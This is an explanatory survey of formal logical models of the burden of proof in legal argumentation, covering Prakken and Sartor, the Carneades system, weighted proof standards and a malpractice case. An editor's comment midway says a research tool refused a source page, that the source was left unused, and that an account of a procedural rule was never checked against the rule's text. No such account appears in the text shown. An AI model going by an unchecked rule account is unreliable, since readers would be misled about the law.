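In their 2007 paper, Prakken and Sartor make arguments about who has the burden part of the logic itself. A party can support or attack a conclusion about the burden like any other, or override it with a higher-ranking argument. If one side answers an argument by merely raising doubt, the other can reply that doubt is not enough, because the doubter has the burden of persuasion on that point.

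An Italian case shows how much can depend on this. Under a 1909 statute, archaeological items found in Italy belong to the state, but items found earlier could become private property. The authorities found archaeological items in the possession of a Mr L. and prosecuted him for archaeological theft. He said the items had been unearthed before 1909 and that he had inherited them. By the end of the criminal trial, "absolute uncertainty remained concerning the time of the unearthing".

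Some Italian precedents required the possessor to prove lawful ownership. The judge acquitted Mr L., following other precedents under which he only had to indicate circumstances that would explain his ownership, and the prosecution then had to disprove them. In the formal reconstruction, the prosecution argues that a possessor has the burden of persuasion, and Mr L. replies that the constitutional presumption of innocence rules this out for an accused person. His argument prevails because constitutional law outranks ordinary law.

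The state then sued Mr L. in a civil court for the same items and won, and Italy's highest ordinary court upheld the decision in 2006. Because no conviction was at stake, he could not rely on the presumption of innocence. The court held that the state could presume ownership, partly because archaeological items usually are state property, and that anyone claiming an exception had to prove it fully. The date of the find was no clearer than before, but Mr L. lost the items because the burden of persuasion had moved to him.

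Prakken and Sartor's American example is about why a burden is put on one side. The parents of a disabled child sued their school district for the cost of a private school, arguing that the education programme it had offered was inappropriate. The statute did not specify who had the burden of persuasion. The parents argued that the district should have it because the district knew more about the programme, and because the burden would encourage schools to put more resources into such programmes. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled against them. It started from the default that the party seeking relief must prove its case, and found that the statute already gave parents access to the relevant information. It accepted that the parents' rule might improve the programmes, but pointed to the legislature's repeated efforts to cut litigation and administrative costs.

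The parents' first argument rests on the sensible principle that a side with much better access to the facts should have to produce them. The Court did not need to reject that principle, because it thought the parents could get the information.

In the logic, a plaintiff has the burden of persuasion on the main claim by default, and can escape it only with a justified argument for a different allocation. The parties can then dispute who has the burden of proving that argument's premises. Prakken and Sartor show that these disputes can be nested any number of times.

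### A judge who rules on the burden

In *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues*, Prakken (2008) gives a third player, the adjudicator, the power to end the argument. In the pleadings phase, the parties make claims, dispute them and give arguments, while the adjudicator rules on procedure. In the decision phase, only the adjudicator speaks.

By default, whoever makes a statement has the burden of production for it. If the plaintiff claims *p* and the defendant asks "why *p*?", the plaintiff must give an argument. The plaintiff can try to avoid this by asking "why not *p*?" in return. The adjudicator must then either rule that question out of order or assign the burden to one of them, and neither can dispute the assignment. The adjudicator can also assign the burden without waiting for the second question. The burden of persuasion is a separate input that the judge fixes between the two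 phases.

Prakken's worked example is a claim for 500 euros under a sales contract. The defendant disputes the signature on the document, and the plaintiff asks why. The judge rules that the plaintiff must produce evidence that the signature is genuine, so the plaintiff points to three other signatures of hers that look the same. She points to one that looks different. She adds that she was insane at the time, and produces a court document declaring her so. The plaintiff disputes that document. This time the judge puts the burden on the party disputing the document, because it looks official, so the plaintiff must show that it is not.

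The plaintiff has an answer, a laboratory report that the document is a forgery, but the judge excludes it because it arrived after the written phase. Prakken notes that the plaintiff would have a winning strategy if the graph still contained the report. The judge decides the case without it even though everyone in the courtroom knows it exists, much as most debate judges would ignore the affirmative's late report on bus routes.

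The plaintiff then argues that even if the defendant was insane, he could not have known it, because she looked normal throughout the negotiations. The judge closes the pleadings before the defendant answers this argument. In the decision phase, the judge accepts the plaintiff's evidence about the signature but rejects his last argument because he might have learned of her insanity by checking the court's register. The plaintiff loses because of this objection, which the defendant never raised and he had no turn to answer.

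The adjudicator in this model may also move an argument against a premise that neither party disputed, and so reject it. Under the burden of contesting, that premise could not be attacked. A court that combined the two models would have to decide, for each undisputed statement, whether the parties' silence also binds the judge.

<!-- Editor: S4 is not used. The researcher found that text after the tool had refused the rule's page and said not to look for it elsewhere. The account of Rule 8(b)(6) therefore rests on the section brief and general knowledge, and nobody has checked it against the rule's wording as the brief asked. -->

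## The Carneades system and premises that stand until questioned

Carneades, a computer model of argument named after a Greek sceptic, applies different rules to different premises when nobody disputes them. Some premises fail without evidence even if undisputed, some hold until somebody questions them, and some hold unless the other side makes a case against them. Gordon, Prakken and Walton, who describe the system in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (2007), designed it mainly for legal disputes. It evaluates the arguments made so far, but separate procedural rules have to settle who speaks when and when the debate closes.

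### Does a question need evidence behind it?

Carneades is designed to solve a puzzle about criticism. Much everyday reasoning follows common patterns, which argumentation theorists call *argumentation schemes*. In an argument from expert opinion, for example, an expert in some field asserts something within that field, so the assertion is plausibly true. Each scheme has *critical questions* that a sceptic can ask. Walton lists six for expert opinion: how credible the expert is, whether the claim falls within the expert's field, whether the testimony implies the claim, whether the expert is reliable, whether other experts agree, and whether evidence supports the claim.

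Suppose the negative team in the bus debate quotes a transport economist who says that cities cut routes after they abolish fares. The affirmative asks whether she is reliable, and the negative does not reply. Under what Gordon and colleagues call the *shifting burden* theory, the question defeats the argument until the negative answers it. Under the *backup evidence* theory, the question has no effect until the affirmative offers some reason to doubt her.

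Either theory gives bad results if applied to every question. If asking is always enough, the affirmative can read out all six questions in fifteen seconds and leave the negative with several minutes of work. If the questioner always needs evidence, the negative can quote an economist who gives no grounds for her opinion, and the affirmative would somehow have to prove that she has none. Gordon and Walton, in *The Carneades Argumentation Framework*, an early description of the system, observed that some critical questions fit one theory better and some fit the other, so they looked for a way to treat each question separately.

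### Three types of premise

Carneades turns critical questions into extra premises of the argument. Whoever designs the scheme gives each premise one of three types:

- An *ordinary premise* needs support from the person making the argument, whether or not anyone disputes it.
- An *assumption* needs no support until someone questions it. From then on it needs support just as an ordinary premise does.
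- An *exception* is a circumstance that would defeat the argument. It has no effect until someone makes a good enough case for it, which is normally the other side's job.

"Assumption" has a weaker sense in Carneades than in Prakken and Sartor's logic of trials, because an assumption in Carneades gives way when someone questions it, while theirs gives way to contrary evidence. The early version of Carneades used the word "presumption", which Gordon and colleagues dropped because a legal presumption is harder to overcome. For example, a prosecutor can't overcome the presumption of innocence just by questioning it.

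Whether a premise holds also depends on the status of its statement. A statement is *stated* once someone uses it in an argument, and *questioned* once someone makes an issue of it. After a decision, it is *accepted* or *rejected*. In the paper's murder example, the defence accepts that there was a killing, so the prosecution need not argue this further.

A further term, *acceptable*, sounds like "accepted" but means something else. A statement is acceptable if the arguments made so far meet the proof standard for it, even if nobody has yet decided the matter. Under each of the three standards that the paper defines, a statement needs at least one argument in its favour to be acceptable. The rules are then as follows:

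| Premise type | Stated | Questioned | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | Holds only if acceptable | Holds only if acceptable | Holds | Fails |
| Assumption | Holds | Holds only if acceptable | Holds | Fails |
| Exception | Holds unless acceptable | Holds unless acceptable | Fails | Holds |

An exception "holds" when the circumstance it describes does not block the argument, so its entries are the opposite of those for an ordinary premise. An argument is *applicable* when all its premises hold.

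Assumptions follow the shifting burden theory, because they lose their automatic support when questioned. Exceptions follow the backup evidence theory, because their entries are the same whether they are "stated" or "questioned".

### Questioning the economist

In Gordon and colleagues' model of argument from expert opinion, the ordinary premises are that the person is an expert in the field and that she made the assertion. The assumptions are that she is credible and that there is evidence for her claim. The exceptions are that she is unreliable and that other experts contradict her.

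Suppose first that the affirmative never mentions the economist. If the negative gave her credentials and the quotation, and the judge accepts both, the argument is applicable. If the negative read only a name and a quotation, the argument fails, although nobody attacked it. Grounded semantics would label the same argument IN. The debate coaches who refuse to vote for an incomplete argument, even a dropped one, apply a rule similar to that of Carneades.

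Now suppose the affirmative does respond, with a single question. The effect depends on which question it asks:

- *Is she an expert on public transport?* This concerns an ordinary premise. The question changes nothing, since the negative had to establish her expertise anyway.
- *What evidence is her claim based on?* This concerns an assumption. The argument now fails unless the negative produces some evidence, such as a study of cities that abolished fares.
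- *Is she reliable?* This concerns an exception. The argument stands until the affirmative supplies a reason for doubt, perhaps a run of earlier forecasts that went badly wrong. The negative can then dispute that evidence in turn.

These choices follow the general principle that the side with better access to the evidence should bear the burden of production. An expert who has evidence can usually point to it, so it is fair to ask for it. The burden of showing that an expert is unreliable falls on the side making that charge, because it can cite a particular mistake much more easily than the other side can prove that there has never been one.

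The principle does not settle every case, and the designers describe the type of a premise as a matter of policy. Their examples treat an expert's credibility as an assumption, so merely questioning it shifts the burden. But in the murder trial, they treat an eyewitness's lack of credibility as an exception, so a lawyer who doubts the witness has to bring evidence.

Carneades does not solve the problem of the last word, and assumptions can make it worse. If the affirmative waits until the final speech to ask for the economist's evidence, the premise becomes "questioned" and fails. The system has no status for a question asked too late to be answered. A question also takes less time than a counterargument, so a debater with thirty seconds left could defeat several arguments. To prevent this, leagues that ban new arguments in late speeches would need to ban new questions too.

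### Weights and thresholds

Whether a statement is acceptable depends on its *proof standard*, which can differ from one statement to the next. The 2007 system ranks arguments without numbers. In *Proof Burdens and Standards*, Gordon and Walton (2009) replaced the ranking with weights between 0 and 1, which an audience assigns (in a trial, the judge or jury).

For a given statement, let P be the greatest weight of any applicable argument for it, and C the greatest weight of any applicable argument against it. If there is no applicable argument against it, C is 0. The legal standards then become progressively harder to meet:

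| Standard | Condition |
|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | At least one applicable argument for the statement |
| Preponderance of the evidence | The above, and P > C |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The above, and P > α, and P − C > β |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | The above, and C < γ |

Another standard, *dialectical validity*, uses no weights and requires an applicable argument for the statement and none against it. The thresholds α, β and γ have no fixed values because they depend on the rules of the dialogue.

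Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.4 and γ is 0.2, and one side's best argument weighs 0.8 while the other's weighs 0.3. The stronger side meets the standard of clear and convincing evidence, because 0.8 exceeds α and the gap of 0.5 between the two arguments exceeds β. It does not prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, because the opposing argument's weight of 0.3 exceeds γ.

The threshold α matters most when an argument goes unanswered. If the economist's argument weighs 0.3 and the affirmative has no reply, C is 0 and the argument passes on the preponderance of the evidence. It fails under the clear and convincing standard because 0.3 is below 0.5. A judge using that standard can therefore reject a weak argument without inventing a reply to it, which the strict approach to judging by the flow does not allow. But the judge has to decide how much the argument weighs, and debaters who distrust judges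 will object to that.

Only the heaviest argument on each side counts, so ten weak arguments against a statement have no more effect than the strongest of them. This removes some of the reward for spreading. Gordon and Walton, in *A Formal Model of Legal Proofs Standard and Burdens*, explain that they don't add up weights because arguments are rarely independent. They borrow Prakken's example of two witnesses who say the same thing but come from a group whose members are more likely to confirm each other's statements when the statements are false, so their agreement weakens their testimony. In the model, the audience judges such effects and includes them in the weight of a single combined argument.

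They also reject the idea that a standard of proof is a probability, such as 0.51 for a preponderance. The required statistics are seldom available, and people argue about facts largely because they lack that kind of knowledge.

The scintilla standard applies to the burden of production. It seems too easy to meet, since even a worthless argument might meet it. Gordon and Walton reply that the other side can still defeat such an argument by questioning it or attacking its premises. This reply depends on the other side having the time and skill to do so.

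The later model also treats silence more simply. Arguments have only premises and exceptions, and assumptions belong to the audience. If nobody questions a claim in the opening stage of the dialogue, it counts as conceded and the audience must assume it is true. This rule resembles the burden of contesting in civil pleadings. It makes fewer distinctions than the 2007 table, in which an unsupported ordinary premise fails even if the other side does not question it.

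### What happens to a tie

Under the preponderance standard, a tie means that neither the statement nor its negation is acceptable. Carneades then treats any argument that needs the statement as failed, so it has no effect on anything else. Grounded semantics would leave the argument undecided, which could make whatever it attacks undecided too.

This difference reverses the outcome of the contract case from the previous section. The buyer relies on a medical statement to show that she was insane, and the evidence about its authenticity is evenly balanced. In Carneades, authenticity does not meet its standard of proof, so her argument for insanity is not applicable. Insanity is an exception to the contract rule, and nobody has established it, so the contract stands, as the law requires. The ordinary argument game does not produce this verdict.

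Logicians disagree about whether a tied argument should lose all its force. Some call it a "zombie" and hold that it should still be able to block other arguments. Gordon and colleagues reply that the choice of standard has already settled who bears the burden. A side that has not met its burden has lost that part of the dispute, so they see nothing odd in ignoring an argument that depends on it. This reply works well for the contract, but less well where doubt is supposed to help the side relying on the exception.

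### Self-defence halfway through a trial

In the murder trial, reasonable doubt about self-defence should lead to an acquittal. But if self-defence remains an exception under the preponderance standard, an even balance of evidence leaves it unproved and the accused goes to prison.

The designers knew this and had the encoding change partway through the trial. In the 2007 paper, self-defence starts with the scintilla standard. Once the accused has met it, the standard changes so that self-defence remains acceptable unless the best argument against it beats the best argument for it. The later model instead removes self-defence from the exceptions and adds "there was no self-defence" to the premises that the prosecution must prove.

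Prakken and Sartor objected to this in 2011 in *On modelling burdens and standards of proof in structured argumentation*, although Prakken had helped to design Carneades. One complaint is that Carneades treats burdens and standards as independent. In law, a court first decides which side must prove a point, and the standard then applies to what that side must prove. In Carneades, every statement has a standard, and a party meets the burden of persuasion for a statement if that statement is acceptable at the end. So if self-defence is acceptable at the end of a trial, the model implies that the accused has met a burden of persuasion they never had.

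Their more damaging complaint is that, after the encoding changes, the prosecution can refute the defence's evidence and still lose. Suppose the only witness to the knife attack turns out to have been abroad that day. The case for self-defence has collapsed, and the prosecution ought to win. But "there was no self-defence" is now a premise that needs an argument, and showing that the witness lied does not supply one. The murder charge therefore fails because the prosecution has offered no evidence of its own on that premise.

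The 2007 method has the same flaw. Under its special standard, self-defence is rejected only if there is an applicable argument against it, so it can still be accepted when no argument for it remains.

Gordon and Walton do not seem to have published a direct reply. The 2007 paper offers a partial defence by presenting the reallocation of burdens during a dialogue as a feature. The law also changes what the prosecution has to prove once there is some evidence of self-defence, so a model that changes at the same moment is not obviously wrong. This defence answers the charge of inconvenience but not the case of the lying witness. A judge could switch the premise back to an exception when the witness is discredited, but would then have to work out the right verdict before choosing the encoding. Gordon and colleagues had also said they did not claim that any of their standards adequately modelled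 the legal ones.

Prakken and Sartor instead propose their own model, in which the burden of persuasion helps determine which attacks succeed. Two years later, *How to formalize Informal Logic* (Walton and Gordon, 2013) still used proof standards to resolve conflicts in Carneades.

### Carneades as a Dung graph

The 2007 paper argued that models like Dung's could not capture these distinctions because they represent only relations between statements, not the dialogue. Van Gijzel and Prakken (2012), in *Relating Carneades with abstract argumentation via the ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, showed that a Dung graph can reproduce the verdicts if it is drawn differently. They used ASPIC+, a framework that builds arguments from premises and rules, determines which arguments defeat others, and produces an ordinary argument graph.

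The translation splits each Carneades argument into two steps, the first from the premises to the claim that the argument is applicable, and the second from that claim to the conclusion. An established exception attacks the first step. An opposing argument attacks the second if it is heavy enough under the relevant proof standard, which for a preponderance means at least as heavy as its target.

Take the Nixon diamond, with equal weights and the preponderance standard. The graph now has four arguments:

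| Argument | Attacked by | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The Quaker argument is applicable | Nothing | IN |
| So Nixon was a pacifist | The Republican argument is applicable | OUT |
| The Republican argument is applicable | Nothing | IN |
| So Nixon was not a pacifist | The Quaker argument is applicable | OUT |

Both conclusions are undecided in the usual graph, but here both are OUT because each has an attacker that nothing can defeat. The labelling procedure is the same, but it treats ties differently because the graph has different arrows.

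The graph has no cycles, so all of Dung's semantics give the same single answer. Van Gijzel and Prakken prove that this answer matches the one from Carneades, given one amendment to Dung's rule for unattacked arguments. An argument that uses an unsupported premise can neither be accepted nor defeat anything, even if no one attacks it. A judge with an ordinary solver could get the same result by leaving such arguments out of the graph.

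The translation covers a single stage of a dialogue and starts from a fixed list of what the audience assumes, so someone has to decide what each silence meant before drawing the graph. In one family of examples, a program that generates every possible combination also turns 2*n* Carneades arguments into 2ⁿ chains. Van Gijzel and Prakken sketch a method that avoids this growth by keeping one acceptable argument for each conclusion.

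Translating Carneades into another framework allows it to handle cycles, which the original system banned. Brewka and Gordon, in *Carneades and Abstract Dialectical Frameworks*, had already lifted the ban by translating the system into a generalisation of Dung's graphs where each node has its own rule for acceptance. Their example is a traveller who will go to Greece unless she goes to Italy, and to Italy unless she goes to Greece. Van Gijzel and Prakken's version also handles this example, accepting neither trip under grounded semantics and allowing either under preferred semantics.

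Brewka and Gordon called Carneades "a moving target", and it kept changing. Version 4, from 2016, uses a new model from Gordon and Walton's *Formalizing Balancing Arguments*, designed for weighing the pros and cons of several options. Argumentation schemes now supply functions for weighing arguments, and the designers chose not to force the process into Dung's method. *Cumulative Arguments in Artificial Intelligence and Informal Logic* (Walton and Gordon 2017) uses such functions for arguments that gain strength together. Under the earlier standards, these arguments could be handled only if the audience combined them.

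Gordon (2018) argues that this kind of weighing is probably more typical of human argument than attack is, and that attacks cannot capture it simply and intuitively. The bus debate gives some support to this view, since a judge there can accept an objection and still vote for the plan.

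## A malpractice case with evenly balanced evidence

The contract case showed that a labelling procedure cannot follow the law on ties if it uses only the arrows. Someone has to add the burden of persuasion, either to the arrows before the labelling starts or to the labels after it ends. Researchers have tried both approaches on a medical malpractice claim.

In *The Burden of Persuasion in Structured Argumentation*, Calegari, Riveret and Sartor (2021) describe a doctor who failed to diagnose a patient's cancer, which spread and became incurable. Nobody disputes the harm. The medical guidelines called for certain tests, and a doctor who followed the guidelines counts as careful. The evidence on whether the doctor ordered all the tests is evenly balanced.

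A patient who sues usually has to prove both the harm and the negligence. Some laws shift part of that burden to the other side, for example because one side has easier access to the evidence or because the weaker side needs protection. Under the Italian rule used in this case, the patient has to prove only the harm, and the doctor is then liable unless she proves that she was not negligent. The doctor has not proved this, so she should pay.

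### Seven arguments, six undecided

Calegari and Sartor (2020), in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, draw the case as a graph of seven arguments:

| Argument | Attacked by | Label under grounded semantics |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor harmed the patient | Nothing | IN |
| She followed the guidelines | She did not follow them | Undecided |
| She did not follow the guidelines | She followed them | Undecided |
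| She followed them, so she was not negligent | She did not follow them; she was negligent | Undecided |
| She did not follow them, so she was negligent | She followed them; she was not negligent | Undecided |
| She was not negligent, so she is not liable | She did not follow them; she was negligent | Undecided |
| She harmed the patient, so she is liable | She is not liable | Undecided |

The two arguments about the guidelines attack each other, as in the Nixon diamond, so both are in doubt, and so is everything that depends on them. The argument against liability attacks the argument for it, but not vice versa, because the rule that excuses careful doctors has priority over the rule that makes them pay for harm. A judge who dismisses any claim that is not IN would award the patient nothing, which is the wrong result in law.

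### Adding the burden to the arrows

Prakken and Sartor (2011) distinguish two kinds of burden of persuasion. Under the *default burden*, the side that makes the main claim normally has to prove it, along with whatever that side offers in support. An *inverted burden* requires the other side to prove a statement it uses to resist the claim. Here the patient has the default burden for compensation, and the doctor has an inverted burden for "I was not negligent".

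The difference matters only when a party fails to meet the burden. Under a default burden, the statement remains unproved and the court can stay agnostic about it, but under an inverted burden the court must accept the opposite statement. So when the burden is inverted and the evidence on negligence is evenly balanced, the court has to treat the doctor as negligent. According to Prakken and Sartor, criminal law never inverts the burden of persuasion, but civil law sometimes does.

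The model builds this into the definition of defeat. Each argument has a weight *w*, and each proof standard has a margin β, which is 0 for a preponderance of the evidence. Suppose argument A contradicts argument B, either at its conclusion or at an earlier step, and call the part of B that A contradicts B′. Whether A defeats B depends on the burden attached to A's conclusion:

1. If A's conclusion has an inverted burden, A defeats B when *w*(A) > *w*(B′) + β.
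2. If it has a default burden, A defeats B when *w*(A) ≥ *w*(B′).
3. If it has no burden, A defeats B when *w*(A) + β ≥ *w*(B′).

The published definition joins the clauses with "or else", so a reader has to pick the one clause that fits the burden. With a plain "or", a doctor's argument could fail the first clause but still satisfy the third, and the inverted burden would have no effect.

In Prakken and Sartor's version of the facts, the patient had appendicitis. He argues that the operation was not risky and that the doctor was therefore negligent. The doctor replies that she has a good past record. The conclusion "not negligent" has an inverted burden, "negligent" has none, and β is 0.

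| Weight of patient's argument | Weight of doctor's argument | Does his defeat hers? | Does hers defeat his? | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | No, 0.4 < 0.6 | Yes, 0.6 > 0.4 | OUT |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes, 0.6 ≥ 0.4 | No, 0.4 < 0.6 | IN |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes, 0.5 ≥ 0.5 | No, 0.5 is not more than 0.5 | IN |
| 0.5, with a default burden on "negligent" instead | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Undecided |

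The doctor's argument has to be stronger than the patient's, while his only has to match hers, so a tie favours him. The last row shows the result under the usual rule, where the patient has to prove negligence. Prakken and Sartor use the numbers only as shorthand for judgements such as "stronger" or "much stronger", and warn against reading anything more into them.

The clauses also imply that an inverted burden always produces a winner. If A has the inverted burden and B has none, A defeats B when *w*(A) > *w*(B) + β, and B defeats A when *w*(B) + β ≥ *w*(A). Exactly one of these conditions is true for any pair of weights. With a default burden on A, both arguments succeed whenever *w*(A) lies between *w*(B) and *w*(B) + β. A stricter proof standard has a larger β, so the issue stays undecided over a wider range of weights.

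That range is easiest to see in the murder trial, where the prosecution has a default burden to show there was no self-defence. Prakken and Sartor set β at 0.8 for proof beyond reasonable doubt. In their examples the two weights add up to 1, so the prosecution wins the point outright only if its argument weighs more than 0.9.

| Weight for self-defence | Weight against | Does "against" defeat "for"? | Does "for" defeat "against"? | Punishment |
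|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | Yes, 0.95 ≥ 0.05 | No, 0.05 + 0.8 < 0.95 | IN |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Yes, 0.7 ≥ 0.3 | Yes, 0.3 + 0.8 ≥ 0.7 | Undecided |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | No, 0.4 < 0.6 | Yes, 0.6 + 0.8 ≥ 0.4 | OUT |

The published text uses "justified" for the middle row, which must be a slip. The two arguments defeat each other, so the right word is "defensible", which the paper uses in an earlier discussion of the same situation. The accused goes free because the case for punishment is not IN.

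Self-defence remains an exception throughout the trial, so discrediting the only witness to the knife attack is enough to restore the conviction, unlike in Carneades. The model also produces an ordinary argument graph that any grounded solver can label, which was not possible with the role-swapping game.

Someone still has to decide which statements carry a burden, and each decision affects others. Suppose the doctor adds that the operation was risky because the patient had bad circulation, and each side produces medical tests of his circulation. Prakken and Sartor think her claim about the risk should also have an inverted burden because it supports her defence, and so should her claim about his circulation. If the tests are equally convincing, she loses on circulation, so her argument about risk fails too. Prakken and Sartor describe this inheritance of burdens informally and leave a formal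 definition to future work.

### Revising the labels afterwards

Calegari and Sartor label the graph under grounded semantics, keep every IN and OUT, and then use the burden to revise the labels of the undecided arguments rather than to change the arrows. The revision depends on an argument's *counterarguments*, which support the opposite conclusion, and on its *steps*, the smaller arguments on which it directly rests. One argument is stronger than another if the rule in its last step has priority.

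| Where the burden lies | The argument becomes IN if | The argument becomes OUT if |
|---|---|---|
| On its own conclusion | Every counterargument that it does not beat is OUT, and all its steps are IN | Some counterargument that it does not beat is IN or undecided, or some step is not IN |
| On the opposite conclusion | No stronger counterargument is IN, and no step is OUT | A stronger counterargument is IN, or some step is OUT |
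| On neither | Every counterargument that it does not beat is OUT, and all its steps are IN | A stronger counterargument is IN, or some step is OUT |

An argument that meets neither condition stays undecided. With the burden on "not negligent", the malpractice case runs as follows:

1. Neither side has a burden on whether the doctor followed the guidelines. The two arguments are equally strong, so both stay undecided.
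2. The doctor's argument that she was not negligent has an undecided counterargument and an undecided step. Either would be enough to make it OUT.
3. The argument that she was negligent has the burden on its opposite. No stronger counterargument is IN and its step is not OUT, so it becomes IN.
4. The argument that she is not liable rests on her not being negligent, so it becomes OUT.
5. The argument that she is liable rests on the harm, which is IN, and its only counterargument is OUT. It becomes IN, and she has to pay.

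If the law put the burden on "negligent" instead, the same rules would make that argument OUT and the patient would lose.

In the malpractice result, the doctor is negligent, but whether she followed the guidelines is undecided. Calegari and Sartor accept this because a court can hold her negligent for failing to show otherwise while remaining unsure what she did. For readers who think that accepting a conclusion means accepting its premises, they offer a further stage called *completion*, which extends the labels until they satisfy the ordinary labelling rules again. Completion makes "she did not follow the guidelines" IN, which seems to go too far because the evidence about the tests is still evenly balanced. Completion is also not always possible. In one of their examples, an argument with the burden leads by further steps to its own denial, and no complete labelling exists.

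### Doubt about an earlier step

The two methods can give different verdicts because the evidence conflicts over the guidelines, one step before the question of negligence. Under Prakken and Sartor's clauses, with the same seven arguments, equal weights and an inverted burden on "not negligent" only, the patient's argument for negligence strictly defeats the doctor's argument against it. But the patient's argument depends on the doctor not having followed the guidelines, and the arguments on that point still defeat each other. Negligence and liability therefore both stay undecided.

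The doctor has failed to prove her defence, yet the patient has not won. A judge using this model has to extend the inverted burden to "she followed the guidelines" to get the legally correct verdict, as the informal account of inheritance would suggest. Calegari and Sartor need no extra allocation of the burden, because in their model doubt about any step defeats an argument that carries the burden. In their example, a prosecutor relies on a witness to show that a killing was not in self-defence. If the witness may be unreliable, the prosecutor has not met the burden.

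Calegari and Sartor's method also needs less information than Prakken and Sartor's. It requires a list of burdens and an order of priority among rules, whereas Prakken and Sartor require a weight for every argument, a list of inverted burdens and a proof standard for each statement that has a burden. A judge may find it easier to rank arguments than to weigh them, but a ranking doesn't show how much stronger one argument is than another. In a murder trial, a slightly stronger argument against self-defence would win outright, as though the standard were a preponderance of the evidence. The 2020 paper leaves proof standards as an extension, and *Burdens of persuasion and standards of proof in structured argumentation* (Calegari and Sartor, 2021) returns to them.

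The two models also differ on what follows when a burden is not met. In Calegari and Sartor's version of the murder trial, a woman has shot a robber in her house, and the evidence conflicts over whether he was threatening her or running away. The prosecution has the burden of proving "no self-defence" and cannot meet it, so self-defence is labelled IN. Prakken and Sartor would leave it undecided. She goes free either way, but "undecided" seems the better label because an acquittal normally means only that the prosecution failed to rule out self-defence. The choice of label could affect the outcome if another claim depended on whether she had acted in self-defence.

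### Combining the two methods

Calegari and colleagues apply the burden of proof to both defeat and labelling. In their 2021 model, an argument with the burden can defeat an opposing argument only if it is the stronger of the two. It also becomes OUT if any argument that defeats it is IN or undecided. All other arguments follow the ordinary labelling rules.

The patient still wins, but the court commits itself to less along the way:

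| Statement | Prakken and Sartor, with the burden extended to the guidelines | Calegari and Sartor, 2020 | Calegari and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She followed the guidelines | OUT | Undecided | Undecided |
| She was not negligent | OUT | OUT | OUT |
| She was negligent | IN | IN | Undecided |
| She is liable | IN | IN | IN |

In the 2021 model, the doctor pays because her defence failed, and the court never has to find that she was negligent. Similarly, in the murder trial, the charge is OUT and the woman goes free, while self-defence remains undecided.

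The patient also has a burden in this model, since he must persuade the court that the doctor is liable. He can meet it because her defence is already OUT. *Burden of Persuasion in Meta-Argumentation* (Pisano, Calegari and colleagues, 2022) shows that this result depends on which of two consistent solutions is selected. The paper adds a second graph above the ordinary one, with arguments about whether a statement has a burden, whether the party has met it, and whether an attack still counts. The doctor fails to meet her burden in both solutions, but the patient meets his in one and fails in the other, where he gets nothing. To recover the legal result, the paper selects the solution with the most burdened arguments labelled IN.

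In the upper graph, evidence can also create a burden. In the example, a woman says that her employer passed her over for promotion because of her sex. She offers indications of discrimination, which under the rule used put the burden on the employer to prove that there was none. The remaining arguments for and against discrimination are evenly balanced, so the employer loses. Without the indications, the employer would have no burden and the issue would stay undecided. *Burden of persuasion* (Pisano, Calegari and colleagues, 2023) followed with an implementation that handles inverted burdens.

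### Experts who argue in a circle

Kampik, Gabbay and Sartor (2021), in *The Burden of Persuasion in Abstract Argumentation*, apply burdens directly to Dung's graphs, without considering the arguments' internal structure. In their malpractice case, the doctor's expert says the doctor was careful because the therapy usually succeeds, as a leading journal reported. The patient's expert replies that a more successful therapy exists. The court's expert objects that the evidence for the other therapy covers too little of the literature. But the doctor's expert has claimed that one journal is enough, which counts against that objection.

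The three experts' arguments form a loop in which each attacks another, and the argument from the doctor's expert also attacks the claim that the doctor is liable. Grounded semantics leaves all four arguments undecided, and preferred semantics does not help because its only acceptable set is empty. Kampik and colleagues therefore use more permissive semantics that allow a judge to accept any one argument in the loop. This gives three possible outcomes. The doctor is not liable if the judge accepts her expert's argument, but she is liable if the judge accepts either of the other two.

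The burden is then used to filter the possible outcomes. The method starts with the arguments that have no burden, here only the claim that the doctor is liable, and keeps the outcomes that preserve as much as possible of what a judge would accept from those arguments alone. The doctor is liable in both remaining outcomes. Grounded semantics always gives exactly one outcome, which leaves nothing to filter. Kampik and colleagues call such semantics "burden agnostic" because a burden cannot change the result under their method.

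They also criticise the 2021 model of Calegari and colleagues for rejecting arguments because of doubts that make no difference. Their abstract example can be applied to a doctor. Suppose one witness says that she ordered only a blood test, another says that she ordered only a scan, and neither is more credible. The patient objects that she ordered no test at all, which is false whichever witness is right. Grounded semantics still leaves his objection undecided, because neither witness's account prevails over the other. An undecided objection is enough to defeat an argument that carries the burden of proof, so the doctor's defence is OUT.

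This criticism seems right, and it would matter to anyone using the model on a real transcript, where two sources often disagree about details but agree on the main point. In Kampik and colleagues' own method, the defence is IN in both possible outcomes. They also raise the related problem that an argument that attacks itself stays undecided, so in the 2021 model it can still defeat an argument that has the burden.

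Their method has no proof standards. It allows several levels of burden and does not always produce a single winner. In one example, two arguments without a burden attack each other, and both outcomes survive the filter. Kampik, Gabbay and Sartor (2023), in *A comprehensive account of the burden of persuasion in abstract argumentation*, generalise the filter into a way of selecting outcomes by preference. The legal rule remains a standard illustration of how a burden shifts. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025), for example, uses cases where the plaintiff proves harm and the defendant must prove diligence.

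### If the patient says nothing

Like the role-swapping game, these models settle ties but do not determine how much weight an unanswered argument should get. If the doctor testifies that she ordered every test in the guidelines and the patient does not respond, "not negligent" and "not liable" are both labelled IN on Calegari and Sartor's graph, and the patient loses.

Inverting the burden does not change this result. Prakken and Sartor's clauses apply only when two arguments contradict each other. Calegari and Sartor revise only undecided labels, and the doctor's defence is already IN. Calegari and colleagues reject an argument that bears the burden only if another argument defeats it. They also assume that both sides have met the burden of production, so any question about whether the testimony was good enough to consider must be settled before the graph is built.

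Prakken and Sartor's model sets one minimum requirement. If a statement needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, even an unopposed argument for it fails when the argument's weight is below a threshold borrowed from Carneades. But the weight depends only on the argument's content, so it would be the same whether the patient had no answer to the testimony or had one and ran out of time.

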